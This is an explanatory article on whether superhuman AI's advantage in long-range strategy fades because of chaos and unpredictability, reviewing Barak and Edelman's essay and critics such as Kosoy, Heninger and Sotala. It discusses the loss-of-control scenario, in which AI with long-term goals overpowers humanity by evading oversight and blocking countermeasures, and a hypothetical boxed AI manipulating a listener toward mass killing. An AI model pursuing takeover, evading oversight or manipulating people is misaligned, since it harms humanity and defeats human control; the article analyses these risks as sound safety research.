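# Does the advantage of superhuman AI fade over long time horizons?

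## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much extra intelligence helps with plans that run for years. One view is that it helps rather little. An AI could be far better than people at writing software, breaking into computer networks or working out how proteins fold, and still be an unremarkable strategist, because long-range strategy depends on events that nobody, however intelligent, can foresee. If so, superhuman AI would have a large advantage over short periods, but that advantage would fade over longer ones.

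The claim comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a November 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They expect AI to surpass present human performance in many creative and technical fields over the next few decades, including hacking and marketing, and they grant for the sake of argument that somebody will build AI that can carry out strategies over years. But they question how large an advantage such a system would have. They consider the claim more likely true than false, and say they have not proved it.

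Barak and Edelman compare long-horizon AI with people who use short-horizon AI, not with unaided people, and much of their argument depends on this choice. Long-horizon AI pursues aims whose success shows only after years and across many actors. Short-horizon AI has aims and outputs that someone can judge soon after it acts. (Their own terms are "long-term" and "short-term" AI.) Short-horizon AI need not be passive, since it can drive a car or execute trades. One of their thought experiments is a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other with no humans.

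### The scenario behind the essay

Barak and Edelman argue against what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. They regard the harm that people may do with AI as a tool, such as building deadlier weapons or spreading misinformation, as a real danger but a separate subject.

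Other writers use "loss of control" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases where people passively cede control to machines. The dispute about horizons concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems with their own aims overpower humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that AI systems would need for it, including evading oversight, blocking countermeasures and executing long-term plans. Barak and Edelman's claim is relevant to the last of these.

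In many versions of the scenario, one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that what counts as one depends on the surroundings: a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since a ruler has to withstand attacks as well as launch them. Recent usage stresses how long the lead lasts. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the term covers a lead that its holder can keep or even widen indefinitely. An AI could cause a catastrophe without such a lead, for instance by wrecking both civilisation and itself.

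### Three meanings of "horizon"

People in this debate use the word "horizon" for three different quantities, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple guess. A weather forecast helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, but a couple planning an outdoor wedding ten months away can only go by what the weather is usually like at that time of year. The prediction horizon for weather is therefore somewhere between a day and ten months.

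The goal horizon is how long people must wait before they can tell whether an aim has succeeded. A cook knows by the end of dinner whether the recipe worked, while parents who choose a town to bring up their children in may not know for fifteen years. Barak and Edelman count picking a mix of stocks to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and devising a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade as a long-term one. They also count designing a bridge as short-term, although the bridge has to stand for generations, because engineers have standard ways to test a design's stability before it is built. They use "long-term" to mean planning across large scales of complexity and numbers of people as well as time, and their examples include setting up many companies to raise money and running successful political campaigns in several countries.

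An AI's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a certain kind of tax return takes an accountant three hours and an AI succeeds on half of the returns of that length, its task horizon for tax returns is three hours, even if it finishes each one in five minutes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each AI's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment,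 Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

A task horizon of 16 hours would refer to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is also one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not qualify, because they are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

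A long task horizon is also compatible with a very short goal horizon. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, so the work can be scored as soon as it is done, whether it would take a person ten minutes or a week. One of the measure's main authors warned, in a note on its limitations for METR (2026), against reading much into horizons of months or years. Most human projects of that length involve collaboration, and the suite had no tasks that required back-and-forth with a person. If an AI had a three-year task horizon, the author wrote, there would be no right answer to whether it could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

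The confusion appears in careful documents. In its discussion of loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether AI can operate autonomously for long periods. As evidence of progress, it says that "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate" have doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is METR's trend, which measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long AI operates independently.

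Barak and Edelman's own argument explicitly moves from one kind of horizon to another, from how far ahead anyone can predict to how well anyone can pursue a distant aim. Following the first half requires some idea of why prediction fails.

### Chaos and the growth of errors

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos is the main obstacle to approximating that intellect. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time even if nothing in the system is random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this effect in the early 1960s, when he re-ran a computer model of the atmosphere from rounded starting values and the second run diverged until it looked nothing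 like the first.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the physics, set out the standard treatment. Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance apart, and treat that distance as the error in somebody's measurement of the starting state. In a chaotic system the error grows, on average, as

error(t) = initial error × e^(λt)

where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. A positive λ means chaos, and a larger one means that errors grow faster. A forecaster can put up with error only to a certain size. Setting error(t) equal to that size and solving for t gives the time at which the forecast stops being useful:

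prediction horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

The logarithm in this second formula limits how much a forecaster gains from better measurement. If a system's errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and each halving is presumably harder to achieve than the last. To double the prediction horizon, a forecaster has to square the ratio inside the logarithm, so measurements that were a thousand times finer than the tolerable error must become a million times finer. By contrast, if a clock loses a fixed number of seconds a day, cutting that loss tenfold keeps it accurate for ten times as long. In a chaotic system the horizon depends mostly on λ, a property of the system that the forecaster can't improve.

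The formula is an idealisation. Boffetta and colleagues stress that λ is an average over very long times and applies only while errors remain very small, whereas real forecasters work with sizeable errors over limited periods. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the laws governing the system, and any mistake about those laws adds further error. Nobody has equations of the quality this requires for economies and governments. Barak and Edelman call large real-life systems "chaotic" but say in a footnote that they mean only that sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial, not the full formal definition.

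### A worked case: pinball

A game of pinball shows how quickly the logarithm becomes limiting. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) simplifies the machine to three round disks at the corners of a triangle, on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm. The ball bounces from disk to disk without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it among them for as long as possible.

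Suppose two possible paths of the ball are parallel, a tiny distance d apart, and head for the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where the angle of its surface differs by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing a gap of length L to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart. If L is 5 cm and R is 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. If time in the formula is counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6.

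Suppose the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², roughly 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two paths hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it. The same multiplier gives the result for cruder measurements.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches about 2.4 cm |
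|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| 0.000001 mm | 10.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom's width) | 12.0 |

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre gets about 3.4 bounces. Placing it with atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds fewer than nine bounces.

Nor can the player go much further by measuring more finely still. At that scale Heisenberg's uncertainty principle applies: the more exactly one fixes the ball's position, the less exactly one can fix its velocity, and the error in velocity spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Five is also a cautious figure for the multiplier, since glancing hits spread the paths more widely and the calculation leaves out any initial error in velocity. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, with any simulation and any quality of manufacture, could predict the ball's path among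 the disks beyond 12 bounces, though a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at the eighth. (Professional players do well at real pinball mostly by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.)

### Baseline forecasts and skill ceilings

Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster can still use a baseline forecast, a simple one such as the historical average that takes little skill to make. For weather, the baseline is the climate record for the place and season. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than this record.

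The baseline matters to an argument about intelligence because anyone can look up an average. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with a graph they describe as a cartoon, which is not plotted from data. In it, the best possible forecast takes more skill and data the further ahead it looks, until the system becomes unpredictable. Beyond that point, the best possible forecast is the baseline, so forecasters of very unequal ability will give much the same answer.

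The general term for such a limit is a skill ceiling, the best performance any intelligence could reach at a task. Heninger and Johnson call the gap between human performance and the ceiling "headroom", and they describe two reasons it can be very small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like predicting the thirteenth bounce in Heninger's pinball.

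The ceiling on prediction depends on which question is asked about a system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town on a given afternoon next summer, but it is easy to make a good estimate of the season's average rainfall. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might be better than people at forecasting such statistics. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, which makes the averages hard to forecast too.

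In this vocabulary, Barak and Edelman claim that the skill ceiling for long-range strategy is low and that people with short-horizon AI would come close to it. Both parts are necessary, because even if the ceiling were low, a long-horizon AI would have a large advantage over people who fell well short of it.

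## The case that the advantage fades as the horizon lengthens

The first of Barak and Edelman's six claims is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as horizons lengthen. A forecaster with better data and more computing power can beat the baseline by a wide margin over a short period, but the margin eventually shrinks to nothing.

As a simplified example, suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and predicting the historical average gives an error of 1. An amateur starts with an error of 0.1, and an expert with better instruments starts with 0.01. Each uses their own forecast as long as it beats the historical average, then switches to the average.

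| Days ahead | Amateur's error | Expert's error | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The expert's lead peaks after about a week and disappears after two. A third forecaster, with instruments another ten times better, would keep a lead until about day 20.

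Similarly, in Barak and Edelman's cartoon graph, error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the baseline, and the skill needed for the best possible forecast rises and then falls.

Barak and Edelman find support in the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies unusually accurate forecasters ("superforecasters"). Tetlock advises forecasters to choose questions in the "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, where effort helps most. On easier questions, a rule of thumb comes close to the right answer, and on harder ones, even elaborate statistical models do no better than random guesses. Almost anyone can predict that France will still exist next month, for example, but no expert can predict who will be its president in 2080. Barak and Edelman expect superhuman AI to have a similar zone. They think economic forecasting follows the same pattern as weather forecasting. They also cite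 Swedish test scores, which were lower on average for chief executives and politicians than for doctors and lawyers.

One objection is that the long run contains more than noise, since economies have grown for centuries and technology has kept improving. When the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised this objection in an online exchange, Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which keeps changing but which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything could, and a chaotic part, which is just noise over a long enough period. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and pointed to theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes-or-no answer.

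Suppose a forecaster has ten such inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A rule that copies the first input gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even is right only about 55% of the time, because a single mistake flips the answer.

The example shows that elaborate rules can be fragile when their inputs are unreliable. Barak's argument also requires the predictable part of history to be simple, which the example doesn't show. Kosoy found that claim suspect without a more rigorous statement. It seems more plausible for some questions than for others. Extending a trend line is a reasonable way to forecast a country's total output, but an investor in 1990 could not have used this method to predict which industries would produce the growth.

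### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

Strategists choose actions by comparing their consequences, but great skill at this helps little if nobody can foresee what an action will lead to in ten years. Barak and Edelman call strategies too elaborate for people to follow "three-dimensional chess", and they doubt that such strategies would work outside games. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. The only full justification for the move may be an enormous tree of moves, but the program can rely on that tree because the rules of chess fix what the opponent can do. A company's rivals, customers and regulators can do things that no planner has considered.

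In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page of the research group AI Impacts, Heninger describes an extreme kind of story. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that leads its listener to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with tiny factories ready to kill everyone. Heninger argues that no intelligence could make the predictions such a plan needs, because something along the chain will be chaotic. He concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on stories like this.

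Barak and Edelman imagine two ways a company might use AI to set strategy. In the first, the AI advises a human, who makes the decisions. It simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but it has to explain how its recommendation would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, the AI is the chief executive. It chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it, so everyone else has to follow it blindly.

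Barak and Edelman think AI advisers could well be useful, though perhaps less so than AI engineers, and they see little or no evidence that an AI chief executive's strategies would bring any extra benefit. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust one, given how much people disagree about whether human chief executives have done well. They can't rule out that an AI might have superhuman gut feelings it could not explain, but they see no sign of this in the successes of deep learning. They add that great executives' instincts are often less about particular decisions than about which measures to put first, such as market share over short-term profit.

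To make the contrast more precise, Barak suggested in the exchange with Kosoy that a strategy is purely long-term if it can't be explained by progress on any combination of measures that people can check in the short term and that might go along with long-term success. By this definition, a retailer that loses money for ten years while its market share grows does not have a purely long-term strategy, because people can see the share growing. Barak and Edelman can therefore accept that AI will be very good at reaching distant aims through visible progress, since people with AI advisers could do that too. They doubt only the value of strategies that show no measurable progress until they succeed.

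### What loss of control would require

Barak and Edelman argue that two hypotheses must both be true for AI to overpower humanity. They call an AI "powerful" if it performs far better than all of today's humans across many fields.

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They say an AI has a goal if the simplest explanation of what it did is that it was pursuing that goal. This lets them discuss an AI's goals without taking a view on whether it wants anything.

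Discussions of dangerous AI focus mostly on the first hypothesis, but Barak and Edelman argue mostly against the second. A hostile AI would have to defeat the people of its own time, who will have AI too. If the second hypothesis is false, those people can have short-horizon systems that match the hostile AI at hacking, engineering and science. It could outdo them only in strategy, where, they argue, extra skill helps little. If the hypothesis is true, any country or company that limits itself to short-horizon AI will fall behind those that don't. Competition would push everyone to put systems with long-term goals in charge of the most important work, and people would have no equally capable tools against a system that turned on them.

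Still, safety would not be guaranteed even if the second hypothesis were false. Suitable tools could exist, but people would also have to build them in time and have enough computers to run them. Barak and Edelman are more confident about the supply of short-horizon AI, partly because they think people may be able to extract powerful short-horizon parts from long-horizon systems and because of how developers train AI.

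### Why training may favour short horizons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn a reward. Barak and Edelman's fourth claim is that the useful signal from this training may shrink exponentially as the horizon lengthens. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step might lead to a dead end, the system learns nothing about how to succeed from most attempts.

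Suppose each step of a task has a 10% chance of ruining the attempt. A system then completes a 10-step task, and earns a reward, on about 35% of tries (0.9¹⁰). With 50 steps it succeeds about once in 194 tries, and with 100 steps about once in 38,000. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, could make a huge number of tries. It could also go back to an earlier position and see what a different move would have led to, whereas a company can't replay the past ten years to test another strategy.

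Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. They argue that such systems may gain little long-range skill on the job. A worker reads and hears perhaps 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while an AI might train on a trillion, or 500,000 years' worth. (They write 5 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Many of an AI's basic abilities would therefore already be fixed when it started work.

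They also argue that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is consistent with what the training rewards. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is easy to predict. If GPT-3 had aimed for the highest total score over a whole page, it might have scored badly on the first few words and then filled the rest of the page with "blah". It didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

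This part of the essay is more dated than the rest. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but AI companies have since made it central to training their leading models. The exponential also depends heavily on the chance of failure at each step, and a model that is already competent when reinforcement learning begins fails much less often. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 10%, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Developers can also reward partial progress. The remaining part of the claim is that feedback on aims that take years is hard to get. Developers can have a computer grade a million attempts to repair a program, which they can't do for a ten-year corporate strategy.

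### Heninger's weaker version

Heninger is sympathetic to much of this argument but thinks it needs amending. Among other changes, he would make the relevant horizon depend on how chaotic or complex a system is as well as on time. This makes sense because a pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds, while the planets' orbits stay predictable for a very long time.

Heninger's main amendment is to the falling part of the skill curve. Barak and Edelman assume that once detailed prediction fails, the best remaining method is simple and almost anyone can use it. Heninger replies that finding the best rules of thumb and learning to apply them may itself take great skill. For the weather, the fallback is an average that anyone can look up, but there is no such reference for choosing a business partner or judging when an ally is about to defect. In Heninger's version, as systems become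 more chaotic, the marginal benefit of intelligence falls, meaning that each further increase improves performance less, but the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall.

If the best long-range methods are easy, people can use them too, and an AI far above human level has no lead. If they are hard but only slightly better than ordinary ones, the AI may be the only one to find them, which would give it a small advantage.

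Heninger thinks the advantage would be larger than that, and he doubts that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. He points out that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. He thinks Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill than one might have thought, but not a gap close to zero. This objection is a serious problem for their conclusion, because slightly better long-range decisions in thousands of cases might add up to a substantial effect.

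### Are people already near the ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a related claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that does not depend on the time horizon. They predict that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks where AI will outclass people as it does in chess. They argue that chess rewards fast calculation, which most work does not require. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. They also argue that in many other areas, randomness makes some errors unavoidable and human performance is already close to the limit.

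They name forecasting and persuasion as two such areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They admit that it is hard to say how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or a poor sense of how confident to be.

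Barak and Edelman's case requires that long-range strategy have a low skill ceiling and that people already be close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor assert both for forecasting, even over short periods. If they are right, the case becomes much stronger. Heninger offers some support on persuasion. Parts of the human brain can behave chaotically, with a characteristic time he puts at typically less than a second, so an AI could not perfect a speech by rehearsing it on an exact simulation of the listener. He thinks the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low, though he had not checked how far people can already manipulate one another.

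Some later evidence challenges the prediction about persuasion. Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI systems were reliably better than expert humans at changing people's views on policy and the amounts they gave to charity, although the experts could match the AI when the researchers artificially constrained it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says the experts included champion debaters and political canvassers. Evidently an AI can be more persuasive than experts, on average, without being able to simulate anyone's brain.

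But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate of their own accord. By that standard, the new result does not settle whether the prediction is right. Tadepalli also argues that the persuasiveness AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world, where an AI first has to get people to listen. The experiments do weaken the broader idea that people are already nearly as persuasive as it is possible to be.

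The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had roughly matched top human forecasters by 2026. One would expect parity at this stage whether or not there is a ceiling just above human level. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats AI's forecasting progress from here as the test. If AI levels off near the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills as well; if it keeps improving, people should expect the same elsewhere. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

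Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, rejects part of Alexander's test. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he accepts that forecasting may have a low ceiling but considers it an exception and expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's general view is wrong, but Barak and Edelman's argument remains largely intact, because their doubts about long-range strategy rest on forecasting.

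Narayanan and Kapoor restated their general thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which also announced a book for 2027. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as applying "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and closed with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". The thesis could be true even if both predictions fail, because the predictions compare AI with trained people who have only simple tools, whereas the thesis is that AI will not be more capable than people who have AI to help them.

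### How far ahead to plan with a flawed model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows mathematically when planning less far ahead leads to better decisions for planners that have to learn how their world works from limited data.

The planner's world is a Markov decision process. At each step the planner is in one of several states and picks an action. It receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The planner doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates them from n observations of each action in each state. It then treats the estimates as exact and works out the best policy, a rule for what to do in every state.

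A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the planner looks. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ as much as an immediate one, which gives an effective planning horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ). The horizon is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if γ is 0.99. The problem sets the true horizon, T, over which the policy's results count, but the planner may use a shorter H to compute the policy.

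The planning loss is the difference between the best possible policy and the planner's policy, when both run in the real world and count over the true horizon. Jiang and colleagues take the starting state in which this difference is largest. They prove an upper bound on the loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In terms of horizons, and with the largest possible reward as the unit, the bound is

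planning loss ≤ (T − H) + 2H² × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, which disappears when the planner looks all the way to T. The second is the cost of trusting a flawed model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon, and it shrinks as data accumulate. With little data, the sum is smallest at some horizon shorter than T. If the logarithm stays roughly constant, that horizon is proportional to √n, so a planner with four times as much data should look about twice as far ahead.

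The harm comes from overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Barring ties, a planner that cares only about the next reward has one policy to consider, which is to take the biggest immediate reward in every state. For a far-sighted planner with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be the best one, depending on the transition probabilities. Errors in estimating those probabilities can then easily lead the planner to the wrong policy.

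Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with a true horizon of 100 steps. Planners with little data could do better with a horizon shorter than the true one, and the best horizon tended to lengthen as data increased. *POMRL* (2022) describes the same pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. On four simulated control tasks, the system did best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. With a horizon of 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at its usual setting of 6, even though it observed its surroundings and planned again after every step.

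All this seems to favour Barak and Edelman, since the real world is far harder to model than ten states and two actions, but it also means that whoever has the better model should plan further ahead. With an accurate model, planning short saves computation but risks worse decisions, a loss that Jiang, Singh and Tewari analysed in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016). If a superhuman AI understood politics and markets much better than people do, it could profit from long plans that would be reckless for anyone else.

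The theorem also concerns a planner's ignorance of the true odds. A planner that knows those odds should use the full horizon, however random its world is, so unpredictability alone is no reason to plan less far ahead. Unpredictability can still make long plans useless if every available action leads to the same spread of distant outcomes, because looking further ahead then gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

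The theorem also implies that a planner needs only about four times as much data to double its best horizon, while a forecaster of a chaotic system usually needs a far larger improvement in measurement to do the same. If companies and governments are more like the worlds Jiang and colleagues describe than like a chaotic system such as pinball, superior knowledge could let an AI plan usefully much further ahead. People would share in that gain to the extent that their AI advisers had equally good models.

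## The case that superhuman long-range strategy is still possible

Critics of Barak and Edelman generally accept that long-range prediction has limits, but they deny that these limits make human strategists close to the best possible. Some dispute the argument from chaos, while others describe ways to achieve long-term goals without predicting far ahead.

### Growth that has not settled

Kosoy, in comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, called their argument a misuse of chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within a bounded range of states and over time settle into a fixed statistical pattern that does not depend on how they started. Shuffling a pack of cards has a similar effect. After two or three shuffles the pack still carries traces of its original order, but after enough shuffles every order is equally likely, so arranging the cards beforehand makes no difference.

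Kosoy argued that nothing limits wealth and technology on any scale that matters today. Physics presumably sets a final limit, but humanity is far from it. Economies have kept growing without settling into a fixed pattern, and in a system like this, an early change can have lasting effects.

Suppose a government finds a policy that adds half a percentage point to economic growth every year, in a country where luck typically moves output up or down by 3 points a year. The policy's effect adds up steadily. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the net effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. Ignoring compounding, the totals are as follows.

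| Years | Effect of the policy (points of output) | Typical net effect of luck (points of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 |

After one year, nobody could tell whether the policy was working. After 36 years it matters as much as luck, and after a century it matters more. In a weather forecast, by contrast, noise overwhelms the signal as the period gets longer.

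The example assumes that the policy keeps working for a century and that the government knew which policy to pick. Barak's reply to Kosoy, that the lasting part of history follows fairly simple rules, challenges the second assumption, because a superhuman economist would have little to add if the rules are simple. Economists still argue about what makes countries grow, so the rules can't be very obvious. But growth preserves the effects of accidents as well as plans, and a country that loses a war may still be poorer for it fifty years later. Kosoy's objection refutes the idea that the effects of every choice eventually fade. It doesn't show that a greater intelligence would choose better, since planners may have little room to improve their choices even in an economy that could grow much more.

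Kosoy also suggested how a long-range planner might work. Fast processes often settle before slow ones have changed much, so a slow process depends mainly on where the fast ones settle. The planner can therefore plan the slowest process first and then fit the faster ones to it.

In a region where farmers irrigate with groundwater, a government that wants the water table to be no lower in fifty years can work out how much the farmers may pump each year, and then what price for water would keep them to that amount. It can do this without predicting which farmer will irrigate on which day, which depends on the weather and is unpredictable more than a couple of weeks ahead.

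Kosoy's method works as long as the fast processes settle to averages the planner can rely on and no single fast event can knock a slow process off course. The assassination in Sarajevo in June 1914 took seconds and helped start a war that changed borders across Europe. The method therefore seems sound for water supplies and pensions, but much less so for wars and power struggles, which matter more in the loss-of-control scenario. People also already use it, as when governments plan pensions around birth rates.

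### What people may have left undiscovered

Another objection is that the argument from chaos proves too much. In its crudest form, the argument is that a superintelligence could not achieve much because the world is so hard to predict. The same reasoning would imply that people can't achieve much either, but people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon.

To answer this argument, someone who thinks the advantage fades must hold that people have already found most of the regularities a planner could use, and that what remains is mainly noise. That is hard to establish. They must explain why useful regularities should run out near the present human level without implying that human progress is about to stop, and they must rule out every way of working around chaotic systems or altering them. Without such an argument, there is no particular reason to think that little remains to be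 found.

Human achievement alone is weak evidence that far-sighted planning works. Nobody in 1700 planned the Industrial Revolution, and vaccines and rockets came from many pieces of work that people could test as they went along. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this kind of work. They claim that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence over long horizons, not that it makes achievement impossible. They also attribute human progress mainly to accumulated knowledge. In their view, the crucial difference between Archimedes and Newton was that Newton lived later and had more of other people's work to build on.

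A commenter on the essay gave a version of the objection that is harder to answer. An adult who saves for retirement is far better at planning for the distant future than a six-year-old, which would not be true if intelligence made little difference at long range. Experience accounts for some of the gap, but an AI could have more of that too. Since better thinking evidently improves long-range planning up to some level, Barak and Edelman need to explain why the gains should stop close to the level of a competent adult.

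Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, found the same gap in two arguments that predate Barak and Edelman's. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that this does not imply that people are anywhere near them. Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016 had argued from those limits that in an unpredictable world a planner has to examine exponentially more possibilities to plan a little further ahead, so beyond some point extra intelligence is of limited benefit.

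Sotala also draws on research suggesting that novices deliberate, while experts mostly recognise what kind of situation they are in and so don't examine every possibility. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who took a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on the flames, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant didn't know existed. Nobody had predicted the collapse, but the lieutenant had seen enough kitchen fires to know that this wasn't a normal one. A strategist that knew many more such patterns might outperform people without needing an exponentially larger search.

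But experts acquire these patterns only if they find out how their decisions turned out. Sotala reproduces James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions in which experience does or doesn't produce good judgement. Shanteau put weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters in the first group, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts in the second. Sotala attributes the difference to practitioners in some fields getting too little feedback to improve.

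This suggests a second explanation for the poor record of human long-range strategists. Barak and Edelman think the skill ceiling is low, but it may be high, with people never getting the practice they would need to approach it. Weather forecasters are some evidence for this, since they are among the good performers even though they work on the textbook example of a chaotic system. But the same shortage of feedback would hold back an AI, which might remain far below the ceiling unless it could learn strategy from historical records or simulations. Sotala's point is logically correct, and there may well be a lot of room to improve on human strategists, but it doesn't follow that AI could do so.

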